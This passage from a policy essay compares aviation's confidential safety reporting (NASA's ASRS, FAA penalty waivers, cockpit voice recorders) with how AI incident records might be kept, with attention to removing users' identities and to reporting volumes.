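Aviation keeps one kind of record for learning from mistakes and another for investigating accidents. In the United States, pilots and other aviation workers can report mistakes and hazards to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The space agency NASA runs it, so reports don't go to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying and punishes violations. In *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the FAA promises not to ask NASA for these reports or use them to penalise anyone, except in cases of accidents or crimes.

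Each report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. The *ASRS Program Briefing* explains that two analysts screen every report within five working days, and that an analyst may phone the reporter with questions. NASA then returns the strip without keeping a copy, removes other identifying details and destroys the original report. It keeps broad categories for every report, and adds a more detailed record to a public database for those it selects for further analysis. NASA says the system has never exposed a reporter's identity in more than two million reports.

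NASA asks its questions while it still knows whom to call, then removes the person's identity. The same order would be useful for AI incidents, because a company that immediately reduces a session to labels, with no link to an account, can no longer ask the programmer anything.

The FAA also waives penalties for some people who report accidental violations. It may still record the violation, but it won't impose a fine or suspend a licence if the person reported it within ten days and had no violations in the previous five years. The European Union's Regulation 376/2014 combines voluntary and compulsory reports. Pustozerova and colleagues cite it as evidence that regulators can require reports while still removing identities and not punishing reporters.

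These protections don't cover accidents. NASA forwards reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the reporter's identity attached. Accident investigators can also listen to the cockpit voice recorder, which captures what the crew says. US law bars the investigating agency from publishing the audio but lets it publish relevant parts of a transcript. In a lawsuit, a judge can give the parties access to the recording only if the available transcript isn't enough for a fair trial.

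Cockpit recorders record over old sound, so they can lose evidence just as expiring AI transcripts do. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane in January 2024, the crew's words during the emergency were lost because the recorder kept only two hours of sound and nobody stopped it in time.

The comparison with AI is weakest for the people in the records. Airline crews are a fairly small group of trained employees who know that the cockpit has a microphone and accept it as part of the job. AI users are members of the public, and may discuss an illness or a divorce in the same account they use for invoices. They have no licence to lose, so a waiver of penalties gives them little reason to report a problem, and many wouldn't recognise an incident.

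There are also far more AI sessions than aviation reports. ASRS received an average of 8,841 reports a month in 2023. The invented rule for credential leaks would flag more sessions than that every month at a single developer with only a million sessions.

The engineers who build and monitor AI systems are more like pilots than users are, because they are trained employees and may notice failures that users can't see. A confidential system could encourage them to report these failures to an independent body. Their reports might describe a user's session, so the body would have to remove the user's identity as well as the engineer's, as NASA does for other people named in a pilot's report.
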